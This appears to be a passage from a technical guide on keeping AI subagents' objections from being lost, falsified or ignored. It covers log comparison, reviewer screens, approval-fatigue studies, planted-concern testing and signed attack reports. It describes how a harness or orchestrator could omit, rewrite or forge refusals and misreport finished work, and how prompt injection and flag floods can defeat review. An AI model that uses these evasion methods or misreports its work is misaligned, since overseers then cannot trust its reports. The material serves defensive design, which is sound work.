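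After a run, code compares the ledger with the harness's record:

1. It splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the contents of one tool call, or one tool result.
2. It searches the record for each unit in the ledger. If a unit is missing, the harness left it out.
3. It searches the ledger for each unit in the record. If a unit is missing there, the harness invented or rewrote it.
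4. It ignores a short list of exceptions, such as the last tool result of a run, which the harness records but never sends back to the model.
5. It reports everything else.

The matching is almost literal, allowing only for differences in spacing and in how a format stores special characters, so no model has to judge whether two passages mean the same thing. The researchers wrote 15 to 26 lines of code to split each record format into units. The rest of the mechanism, including the ledger, took about 230 lines.

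If the harness replaced B's refusal with a false answer, the comparison would look like this:

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A: "12,000 inactive accounts found." | Same text | Match |
| B: "I do not approve this list. 340 of the 12,000 accounts are under legal hold…" | Nothing | Left out |
| Nothing | B: "No concerns. All 12,000 accounts checked." | Invented |
| C: request to delete 12,000 accounts | Same text | Match |

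Each search direction finds something the other can't. If the harness left out B's refusal without inventing a replacement, only the search from ledger to record would reveal the omission. Only the search from record to ledger would expose a false entry if B had approved the list and the harness invented a refusal in order to stop the job.

The manager should then receive B's original words from the ledger. The comparison should run before C's first deletion, and it has to run outside the harness, because a harness that hides a refusal could also skip the check. Dai and colleagues compared only finished runs, so they didn't test using the comparison to block an action, but their proxy added only about a millisecond to each model call.

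### How well the comparison worked

The comparison found all 28 false records from the modified aider. Two harder tests used records that the researchers hadn't seen when they wrote the rules for splitting them into units:

| Test | Alterations found | Removed entries found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses running DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 43 of 44 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
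| Three harnesses running GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 84 |

In the DeepSeek test, the comparison falsely flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and one when it also allowed those they added after reading the records. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause, a final tool result that was never sent back to the model. The researchers had already named that exception for one harness and later extended it to two more. Still, a company that adopts this method should expect many false alarms until it has learned the quirks of its own record format.

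The GPT-5.5 test avoids the problem because the researchers set every rule and exception before the first run. The zero counts only mistaken flags, so it excludes the 15 flags that the search for missing entries raised among the 84 records that nobody had altered. Each of those 15 records was missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, the code flagged all 199, so the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything. They later tested two more harnesses under the same fixed rules. The search for invented text again flagged no clean records, and the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations. That total includes five removed entries that the original scoring script had missed because it misread one harness's database format.

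Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run did. A one-line fix stopped this method in a second round of attempts but caused a few more false alarms on one harness.

The same trick works on concern flags. Suppose B had answered "No concerns" about an earlier list in the same run. The harness could copy that sentence into the record of the later check, and the original rule would accept it because B did once write it. The search for missing entries would still find the refusal. Including each task's nonce in B's answer would also reveal the copy.

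These runs were all programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and none tested whether a subagent's objection stayed in the record. The evidence should still apply to B's flag, because the comparison treats all model text alike. In a job with several subagents, the ledger would also need to show which subagent wrote each reply.

### A harness that also lies to the model

A ledger of model traffic contains whatever the harness sends the model, including false information. Dai and colleagues built such a case by changing a failed software test's output to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The false result appeared in both the record and the model traffic, so comparing them revealed no discrepancy.

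The monitor on the programs caught the lie because it had logged the test program's real exit code. A program returns this number when it ends, normally zero for success and something else for failure. The lie took effect in 11 of 14 runs, and a check of the exit codes caught all 11 without flagging any of 14 honest runs.

In the account deletion, a dishonest harness could change the register's response from "340 holds" to "0 holds" before B saw it. B would then approve the list in good faith. An exit code wouldn't expose this, because the lookup succeeded. The register would need its own log of what it returned, which the company could compare with the result B received.

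### PeerReview and exchanges between organisations

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to check one party's record against another's in networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. When a computer sends a message, it includes a signed commitment that the message is in its log, and the recipient returns a signed commitment of its own. Other computers act as witnesses, collecting these commitments and checking them against the logs.

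This works well when B runs on a law firm's servers, where the manager's company can't install a proxy. The firm sends B's flag, and the company's software returns a signed receipt confirming that it logged the flag. If the company later produces a log without the refusal, the firm can prove that an entry is missing. The company can't invent a refusal either, because a log entry for a received message must include the sender's signature.

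If no receipt comes back, the firm can't tell a dishonest recipient from a slow network. PeerReview treats the recipient as suspect until it acknowledges the message. For a refusal, the firm should also contact the manager directly, because C may already be deleting accounts.

PeerReview's witnesses also replay each log on a reference copy of the software and check that the copy produces the same output. This check doesn't carry over to AI agents because it requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way, and a language model may word its answer differently each time. Witnesses can check that B's flag is in both logs, but they can't rerun B to find out whether it should have objected.

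Haeberlen and colleagues also note that the system can't expose a fault that only dishonest participants observe. If the firm and the company agree to erase B's refusal, and no witness has a commitment to it, their logs will match.

### What a second writer cannot see

The same problem arises inside a single company when one operator controls both the harness and the second writer. That operator can remove B's refusal from both records, and the records will still match. Separate passwords for the two systems don't help if the operator has both.

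Copies held by the model's provider can help detect omissions. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of the 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%), though all 426 matched. A company therefore can't assume that the provider has a copy of any particular refusal. But it can regularly anchor the ledger with an outside witness, which at least prevents the operator from rewriting earlier entries unnoticed.

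The comparison also misses some text that never passes through a model. Suppose C's last tool call returns "12,000 accounts deleted" and the run ends there. The harness could record "11,660 accounts deleted", and a developer could detect the change from the customer database's own log but not from the model traffic. The search for invented text also skips the instructions that the harness sends to the model, so to confirm that B's flag quotes its instruction correctly, a developer has to compare the quote separately with the request that the proxy logged.

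A second writer also cannot recover an objection that B never expressed. If B sees the 340 holds and answers "No concerns", the ledger and the record will agree. If the ledger also contains the register's reply listing those holds, code can compare that reply with B's answer and alert the manager. This works for facts that code can look up, but if B doubts whether an old hold still applies and says nothing, neither the ledger nor the record will contain the doubt.

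## Showing flags to people and checking the summary against them

Once B's flag is in the log and a second writer has confirmed that nothing is missing, the manager still has to read the flag, compare it with the orchestrator's report and decide what happens to the 340 accounts. One flag is easy to handle, but a busy system can produce dozens a day.

### The reviewer's view

Suppose the harness has denied C's deletion call and the orchestrator has submitted its report anyway. The gate won't release that text as the final report, but the manager should see it as a draft beside B's flag, because the disagreement between the two is useful information:

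```text
JOB: account deletion                      STATUS: waiting for you
Accounts deleted so far: 0
Next step: permanently delete 12,000 customer accounts (on hold)

Suppose an orchestrator's draft summary says, "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete." An automatic check finds that the draft doesn't mention flag-B-001 and that the database shows 0 accounts removed. Beside the draft, the reader sees the flag itself, a high-severity full refusal from subagent B: "I do not approve this list. 340 of the 12,000 accounts are under legal hold, so the company must keep them. I found no problem with the other 11,660." A signature check shows that the flag hasn't changed since subagent B's report was signed. The orchestrator's comment, "Some of these holds may have expired," appears below the flag and is labeled as unchecked.

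DISPOSITION
( ) Accept the objection: keep the 340 accounts
( ) Overrule the objection: delete all 12,000
( ) Refer to: ____________
Reason: ______________________________        Decide by: 16:00
```

The screen describes the next step by its effect on customers because people judge effects better than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not the command's effect on the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products still show a raw command on a single line.

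But more detail doesn't always help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing the important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent accessed. The summary can therefore link to the 340 account numbers and B's transcript rather than include them.

Each button is labeled with its consequence, because a manager in a hurry could take a button that just says "Accept" to mean accepting the deletion. The harness does not preselect an option, and it requires a reason.

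### From the log to a decision

The check runs in this order:

1. Code lists every flag by its identifier. It takes the list from the log, never from the orchestrator's report, and looks for gaps in the numbering.
2. Code searches the draft for each identifier and compares the draft's numbers with the flag's fields and the harness's own counts.
3. The manager reads the flags that the draft omits or contradicts, then the rest of the flags that need a decision.
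4. For severe flags, the manager or an auditor opens the subagent's transcript.
5. The manager records a disposition. Code adds the name, the time and the exact action that the disposition allows.

Code can do the first two steps completely, provided the orchestrator has instructions to cite each flag's identifier. The next two need judgement, and the last needs someone with the authority to decide. Four possible drafts show where the division falls:

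| Orchestrator's draft | What code finds | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete." | No identifier; the database shows 0 deletions | Nothing, because the draft contradicts the database |
| "Some accounts may merit review (flag-B-001)." | Identifier present, but the number 340 is missing | Whether the wording understates a refusal |
| "340 accounts were on hold, but the holds have expired (flag-B-001)." | Identifier and number present | Whether the holds have expired |
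| "11,660 accounts removed; 340 kept under legal hold (flag-B-001, accepted)." | Identifier, numbers and disposition all match | Nothing further |

The third draft is the most dangerous because it passes every automatic comparison. The harness can catch some drafts like it with a rule that marks a draft as contradicted if the flag is a refusal and has no disposition, regardless of what the draft says about the flag.

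A second model can help with paraphrases, but its findings also need checking. Dubois and colleagues warn that models reading transcripts sometimes report content that isn't there, and recommend making them cite the relevant lines. Code should then look up each citation. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote the evidence for their answers, 4%, 7% and 15% of their citations appeared nowhere in the material. Giving the models an independent ledger along with the record barely changed how often they identified a run's fault, so code should still compare the two. People and models often overlook altered records, so the manager should have help finding discrepancies.

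In step 4, nobody has to read B's whole transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest examining the messages around a moment of interest, such as the five turns before and after it. For B, that moment is the lookup in the legal hold register.

### How many of the flags are real

Suppose a company runs 1,000 subagent tasks a day, and 10 of them involve a real problem. Subagents flag 90% of the real problems, and they also raise a false flag on 5% of the other 990 tasks. The manager receives 9 real flags and about 50 false ones. The general formula for the share of flags that are real is:

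share real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks with a real problem (0.01), *s* is the share of those that subagents flag (0.9), and *f* is the rate of false flags on the other tasks. The table compares two values of *f*, assuming that each flag takes five minutes to read:

| | 5% false flags | 0.5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | About 50 | About 5 |
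| Total | About 58 | About 14 |
| Share that are real | 15% | 65% |
| Reading time | Nearly 5 hours | 70 minutes |
| Real problems nobody flags | 1 | 1 |

Harmless tasks outnumber the others 99 to 1, so even with a false-flag rate of 5%, most flags are false. Better detection barely raises the share that are real. If subagents flagged all 10 real problems in 1,000 tasks and still raised false flags on 5% of the rest, only 17% of the flags would be real. Preventing false flags at the source would help more, for instance by naming the registers and rules that a valid objection can rest on.

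These figures depend on everyone agreeing about which flags are real. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk classified 125 proposed agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human managers may disagree more or less than that, but a company has to define a false flag before it can measure its false-flag rate. If B reports a hold that turns out to have expired yesterday, the company could reasonably count the flag as real or false.

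### How people respond to frequent prompts

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks users for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently push back on proposals they can evaluate, which is a reason to make a flag look more like a plan than a permission prompt.

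Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the data manager. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature that replaces most prompts with a model's review. Even so, only 17% of testers caught the danger before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Limiting the number of flags won't by itself make anyone read them.

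An experiment with people outside the software industry supports that reading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then saw only the prompts its rules called for.

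| | Approve every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of out-of-scope prompts approved | 40% | 67% |
| Share of all out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 40% |

The rules group saw fewer prompts but gave worse protection. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of the resulting prompts. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other group, because the prompts each person saw depended on their own rules and late recruits all joined the rules group.

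Knowing about the risks may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

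A company should not treat a long run of quick decisions as evidence that its manager trusts the system or that the system is trustworthy. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about repeated approval, which may reflect habit or fatigue. The harness can record how long the manager had each flag open and whether they looked at the evidence. An auditor could then see if a manager had overruled twenty flags in one minute.

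### Grouping, thresholds and sampling

There are three common ways to reduce the reading, and each can hide the concerns that the channel exists to deliver.

Grouping combines flags about the same problem. If three subagents report the same 340 accounts, the manager needs one entry with three names on it. But a loose match can hide a flag about a different problem. Suppose 40 flags concern missing phone numbers in customer accounts, and a model adds B's refusal to the group because it also concerns customer accounts. When the manager closes the group, B's refusal is closed with it. Code should group flags only when their kind, source and affected items match, and show the most severe flag first. A decision on a group should list the identifier of every flag it covers, so that a flag added later stays open.

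A threshold meant to hold back minor flags can also hold back serious ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar tradeoff in a model that screens commands in two stages. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered everything the first had blocked. This cut wrongly blocked commands to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous commands that got through to 17%.

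If flags behaved like those commands, daily alarms at the company with 1,000 tasks would fall from about 94 to 12, and the company would miss about one more real concern each day. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A model could easily make the same mistake with the account deletion, by taking the manager's order to delete inactive accounts as consent to delete the 340 under legal hold. In the experiment with paid testers, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it's much better than a tired person at a first review. The company can use a model safely by letting it raise a flag's priority or add a stop, but never close a flag.

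A threshold should therefore determine only how soon the manager sees a flag. Flags that block work interrupt the manager immediately, and the rest wait in a daily list. The harness should also reject standing rules that don't name a specific kind of flag and a specific source, and each rule should expire. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had pre-approved any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A rule like "Accept all doubts from subagent A" would be equally broad.

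Turan's simulation illustrates why some restraint is still necessary. The model reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of *C* reviews, then becomes less reliable with every further one:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers, so a company can't use these numbers to set its threshold.

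Sampling means reading a random part of the daily list. If the list has 50 flags and one is real, a manager who reads 5 has a 10% chance of finding it. Over ten such days, the chance of finding at least one is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The manager can therefore learn from sampling that the threshold is too high, but will leave most of the real concerns unread. A useful rule is to read the whole list whenever a sampled flag is real.

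The sample should also include reports of "no concerns", because Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing cases where a detector found nothing as well as those it flagged. They also suggest sampling rare but critical categories at a higher rate, which here would mean tasks involving legal duties. Code should draw the sample at random after the reports arrive, so that no model can predict which reports a person will read.

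### False flags, hidden instructions and private data

A channel that always delivers is attractive to an attacker. Suppose someone plants text in a customer's record that causes subagent A to raise a false flag about every tenth account. The manager now has 1,200 flags and could easily miss B's refusal among them.

Turan simulated such a flood with the same fatigue curve and a capacity of 25. The attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. A cautious filter sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, which led the reviewer to approve the malicious one 40% of the time. A more selective filter, which sent only 26% of them, kept the attack from succeeding until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

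A limit for each subagent works better against a single compromised source. For example, after A's fifth flag on a task, the harness could log the later ones but show them as a single entry: "Subagent A has raised 1,200 flags." It counts B's flags separately, so A can't use up B's allowance. However, the entry may contain a genuine concern, and a subagent that has found 1,200 genuine problems looks the same as one under attack. The harness should therefore keep A's dependent work on hold until someone has looked at a sample of the flags.

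A compromised subagent can also stall a job with a single false refusal. When the harness can attach its own count, as with the legal hold register, the manager can overrule the flag quickly. Otherwise the company has to accept the delay, because letting the orchestrator dismiss suspicious refusals would also remove the protection that flags provide.

The second kind of abuse is hidden instructions. A flag might contain the text "log in here to confirm the holds", with a link to an attacker's website, or a claim aimed at the orchestrator that the manager has already approved the deletion. For people, the harness should display statements as plain text without working links or images. The manager then has to open the register separately, which takes longer.

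Anthropic's system is a partial precedent for showing flags to models. When a subagent finishes, a classifier reviews its actions, and if it finds something suspicious, the harness still delivers the result, with a warning above it. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because an agent could use its own prose to talk the classifier into a wrong decision. But a classifier that never reads B's prose can't judge B's objection. A model that does read flags, for example to sort them, should have no tools and a fixed output format, as in FIDES. Planted text could then cause a wrong category but couldn't start a deletion.

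Showing flags verbatim can also expose private data. B might write, "Account 20718843 belongs to a customer who is suing us over an injury." The manager needs to know about the hold but perhaps not about the injury. The best defence is to tell B to keep personal details in the evidence file, which has its own access rules. Code can also mask account numbers and email addresses on screen while the log keeps the signed original.

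Masking makes the display differ from the text that B signed, so the screen must mark each masked passage and let an authorised reader reveal it. Masking also misses some private facts, such as the injury in B's sentence, which no pattern search would find. Asking B to leave details out makes the flag vaguer, so a manager may have to open the evidence file more often.

### The duty to answer

A flag that nobody has to answer may never be read. Each blocking flag therefore needs a named recipient, a deadline and a backup recipient. In the account deletion, B's flag arrives at noon and the data manager has until 16:00 to answer. If the manager hasn't answered by 14:00, the harness also sends the flag to the company's head of legal. If neither has answered by 16:00, the job ends as REJECTED and none of the 12,000 accounts is deleted.

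The second recipient should normally receive the flag only after a delay. If both people receive every flag at once, the reading doubles, and each may assume the other will respond. An exception is a decision the first recipient has no authority to make. A data manager probably can't overrule a legal hold, so if the data manager chooses "overrule" for this flag, the harness should send that decision to the head of legal for confirmation.

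Human organisations have faced the same problem. During the Vietnam War, the US State Department created a way for its staff to object to foreign policy. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the first instructions, from November 1971, didn't require the department to act on a dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office that had to respond. In April 1972 the department gave that job to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff.

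The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, contains rules that translate well to concern flags:

| Rule for dissenting staff | Equivalent for B's flag |
|---|---|
| A message needs no clearance, and an embassy's head must promptly authorise its transmission without having to agree with it | The orchestrator can comment on the flag but can't hold it back |
| The Director of Policy Planning must acknowledge it within two working days | The harness confirms at once that it has stored the flag |
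| The director must normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days | The manager must record a disposition and a reason by 16:00 |
| Copies go immediately to a fixed list of senior officials and to the Open Forum's chair, who monitors the channel and clears the replies | Someone other than the manager can see every flag and every decision |
| Performance reviews may not hold the use of the channel against an employee | The company doesn't rate subagents by how few flags they raise |

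The last rule matters even though a subagent has no career to protect. If developers prefer the models and prompts that produce the fewest flags, they will gradually select for subagents that don't report concerns.

The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes the same deadlines, and the State Department's current manual still refers to an internal dissent channel. The deadlines are realistic because the channel receives few messages, averaging almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The company in the earlier example receives 58 flags a day, so it can set such deadlines only for flags that block work. A rule can assign the others to the daily list.

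In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), the director of policy planning explained that a deputy usually first handles a dissent sent through the channel, together with whoever covers the subject. When a dissent about Afghanistan arrived in 2021, nobody on the staff was assigned to that country, but they still answered it and quickly began to study what a Taliban takeover would mean. A named recipient without the right expertise needs someone to consult, so the manager's screen includes "Refer to".

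The duty to reply to a dissent doesn't include a duty to agree with it, and outsiders can't easily tell how often dissents change anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department doesn't publish them. Berndt and Holzer say that dissents have shifted timelines and prompted policy reviews, but Holzer used to oversee the channel. Recipients can also deny that a message exists. In the Foreign Service Journal (2026), a signatory of a dissent against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development says that the Secretary of State publicly denied the cable's existence. The signed receipt that B's side gets for its flag guards against such a denial.

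The reply also has to reach the subagent, which is harder than it sounds because B's run may have ended hours earlier. The harness can store the reply with the flag and give both to the next subagent that checks the same kind of list:

```text
EARLIER FLAG flag-B-001: 340 accounts under legal hold
Accepted by the data manager.
Reason: the holds are current. Keep these accounts.
Raise a new flag if you find any account on hold, including these.
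```

Without this reply, next month's subagent would have to work out again whether the company honours old holds. The reply includes the last line because an earlier decision can discourage a new objection. If the manager had overruled B, the next subagent might treat the question as settled, even though a court could have imposed a new hold in the meantime.

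## Testing the channel with planted concerns

When the channel loses a concern, the manager gets the same clean report as for a job with no problems, so a company can't tell from ordinary use how many concerns are lost. It can find out by planting known problems and tracking each one from the subagent to the manager's decision.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the company copies its customer database and builds 300 test jobs on the copy, each with one planted concern. In one job, the list includes 340 accounts under legal hold. In another, two record-keeping rules contradict each other. The jobs should cover all six kinds of concern.

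Before the first run, someone writes a registry that lists each planted concern, the evidence needed to find it, and the right response. The registry has to stay outside the harness, which could otherwise give planted concerns special treatment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used such a registry for defects hidden in collections of files. The researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect and stopped reporting a defect once they removed it. Without these checks, a concern that B misses might be one that nobody could have found.

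The scoring code needs a test too. Li and Wang gave every task one scripted run that should pass and at least one that should fail. They also had the test environment record which component made each tool call, so the scores didn't depend on the agents' own accounts. The planted-concern test can follow the same principle:

| Stage | A concern counts if | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | B states the planted problem | The proxy's copy of B's reply |
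| Recorded correctly | The kind, task state and number of accounts match the registry | The flag store and the task record |
| Delivered | B's exact words reach the manager's screen before C's next step | A capture of the screen |
| Given a disposition | The manager records a decision and a reason | The disposition store |

### A rate for each stage

The rate for each stage is the share of concerns that pass it out of those that reached it:

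| Stage | Concerns | Rate | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 300 | | |
| Raised | 240 | 240/300 = 80% | 60 |
| Recorded correctly | 228 | 228/240 = 95% | 12 |
| Delivered | 228 | 228/228 = 100% | 0 |
| Given a disposition | 190 | 190/228 = 83% | 38 |

Overall, 190 of 300 concerns (63%) got a decision. But a second system could reach the same figure with a different fault. Suppose its subagents raise 285 of 300 concerns, its harness records all 285 but delivers only 190, and its manager makes a decision on all 190. That system needs a new delivery route, which would not help the first system.

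The 60 concerns that B never raised have two likely causes, which the company can tell apart using the legal hold register's log. If B never looked up the accounts, the problem is its instructions or its access. If B saw the holds and didn't report them, the company should change either the question it asks B or the model it uses. Whether an agent has read the evidence can make a large difference. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents reported 83% of the planted defects when they had read all the evidence and 2% when they hadn't.

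The 12 wrong records should be checked for patterns. If all 12 are rejections that turned into some other state, a conversion table is probably missing an entry. If they have nothing in common, B is probably filling in the fields badly.

The 38 unanswered flags reached the manager's screen, so the fault occurs after delivery. There may be no deadline or backup recipient, or the manager may have too many flags to read. A disposition also achieves nothing unless it changes what C does, so code should compare each one with the database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation but no response removed the error. The sample excluded successful runs, where corrections may have worked, and a language model annotated the runs.

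Switching to a better model does little to fix the problem of concerns lost in transit. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages agents sent each other on 100 tasks. Adding a path that sent evidence directly to the deciding agent fixed 19% to 27% of the failed runs, whereas changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

### What zero losses can prove

The harness delivered every flag it recorded, but its true loss rate may not be zero. If it loses a fraction *p* of flags, the chance of seeing no losses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

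*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for clinical trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect. With 300 trials and no losses, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 1%. The delivery stage had 228 trials, so its limit is 1.3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with no losses.

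Running that many delivery trials is practical because a short script can stand in for B and send flags without calling a model. The flags should differ in ways that might break the code, such as long statements, quotation marks, other alphabets and two flags at once, since sending the same flag 3,000 times mostly tests one case. The limit doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker will look for a flag that fails.

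### Attacks to include

The company should also interfere with the channel on purpose. Each attack needs an expected response, written down before the test:

| Attack | How to stage it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded flag | Change 340 to 34 in the copy that the orchestrator passes on | The signature check fails, and the manager sees B's original from the flag store |
| Deleted flag | Drop B's report before the harness stores it | B's task has no matching answer, so the harness holds C's task and tells the manager |
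| Changed state | Turn B's REJECTED into COMPLETED | The harness notices that the state contradicts B's signed refusal and sets the parent task to INPUT_REQUIRED |
| Replayed report | Submit B's signed approval from last month | The nonce doesn't match, so the harness treats B as not having answered |
| Log cut short | Remove B's refusal and everything after it, once a witness has signed the longer log | The log fails the consistency check against the head that the witness signed |
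| Flood of false flags | Make A raise 1,200 false flags | The screen shows A's flags as one entry and B's flag separately, and A's dependent work waits |
| Text injected before signing | Plant a line in a customer's record claiming that all legal holds have expired | The harness's own count from the register contradicts B's report, so C's task stays on hold |

The last attack will sometimes succeed when the concern depends on B's judgement, because the harness then has no independent count to compare. The company should measure how often the attack works and treat the result as a known weakness.

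To pass, the system has to raise an alarm, stop C's task, and get B's original words to the manager if any copy survives. The tester should then repeat each attack with the relevant check switched off. If nothing goes wrong, the attack was too weak to test the check.

The tester also has to confirm that each attack took place. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults but excluded the runs for 318 that never reached their target. Counting those runs would have made the systems look more robust than they were. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that helps by injecting faults where agents send and receive messages and marking each one in the record of the run.

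The reworded-flag attack should also include a version that only removes the number of accounts or the evidence, because failures caused by incomplete messages can be hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that 76% of failed runs gave no immediate sign of trouble after a message lost part of its content, compared with 26% after its meaning changed and 10% after an old message replaced it. When the final handoff of evidence didn't arrive at all, every failure gave a sign.

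### Clean tasks and completed work

A system that stops every job would pass all these tests because it never acts against a concern, but it would also never delete an account. The company therefore has to measure completed work as well as lost concerns. Chen and colleagues measured both in their signed-handoff experiment, so they could tell that much of the safety gain came from stopping jobs.

The company also needs clean tasks to measure how often B flags a problem that isn't there. It can build 300 jobs that closely resemble the planted ones but contain no problem, for example by marking all 340 legal holds as expired. If B raises flags on 15 of these jobs, its false-flag rate is 5%. The resemblance must be close because B could otherwise score well by objecting to any list that mentions a hold. Li and Wang made closely matched pairs of tasks by changing a single number. Lowering a company's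 ownership stake from 26% to 24% reversed the correct action.

The other half comes from the planted jobs. When B objects to 340 accounts and the manager accepts, the job should end with 11,660 accounts deleted and 340 kept. If all 12,000 are kept, the concern reached the manager but the undisputed deletions weren't carried out. The tester should also record how long each job waited.

Clean tasks can also reveal side effects of a repair. Xie and colleagues told models acting as conference chairs to judge the arguments rather than count votes. The chairs then followed a vague, mistaken majority in 28% of decisions, down from 48%. But they also followed a well-argued majority that matched the conference's real decision less often, 91% of the time instead of 99%.

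### Publishing signed test results

An outsider, such as the law firm, may want evidence that the company's gate works. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft dated 21 July 2026, proposes that operators attack their own systems and publish the results in a signed document. The draft deals with actions that a system's rules block, not objections that a model writes, so it could cover the gate on C's deletion tool but not B's decision to speak up.

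Each attack runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the system. For the account deletion, an entry might look like this in shortened form:

```json
{
  "attack": "Delete 12,000 accounts while flag-B-001 is open",
  "guard": "No deletion without a disposition",
  "outcome": "refused",
  "refusal_ground": "Denied: flag-B-001 has no disposition",
  "forbidden_event_types": ["AccountsDeleted"],
  "events": ["ListSubmitted", "FlagStored"]
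}
```

The refusal ground is the system's exact error message. The forbidden events are the ones the log would contain if the attack had worked. A real document includes the complete log entries with their hashes. If the gate fails, the outcome is "unexpected_pass", and the operator is supposed to publish that too.

A dishonest operator could run the test once and publish the same log every month. To expose this, each document includes a seed, a 32-byte value that should be new for every run. A public formula uses the seed to generate the test's identifiers, such as the account list's, and to set the order of interchangeable steps. Last month's log has identifiers from last month's seed, so it doesn't match a document with a new seed. The attacks and the forbidden events never vary, so readers always know what the operator tested.

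A reader who has the operator's public key can check the document offline in six steps:

1. Confirm that the version is known and every required field is present, including the seed.
2. Verify the signature on the whole document.
3. Recompute the hash of every log entry and check any signatures on the entries.
4. Confirm that no log of a refused attack contains a forbidden event.
5. Recount the attacks and refusals.
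6. Recompute the identifiers and the order of steps from the seed.

A document can pass all six steps and still report a failed gate, so the reader also has to check that the number of refusals equals the number of attacks.

Sabey acknowledges the main limitation, which is that the operator vouches for its own test. The document doesn't show who ran the attacks or whether the tested software is the version customers use. It covers only the listed attacks, at the time of the run. Both current versions also accept only Ed25519 signatures, which operators may soon have to replace.

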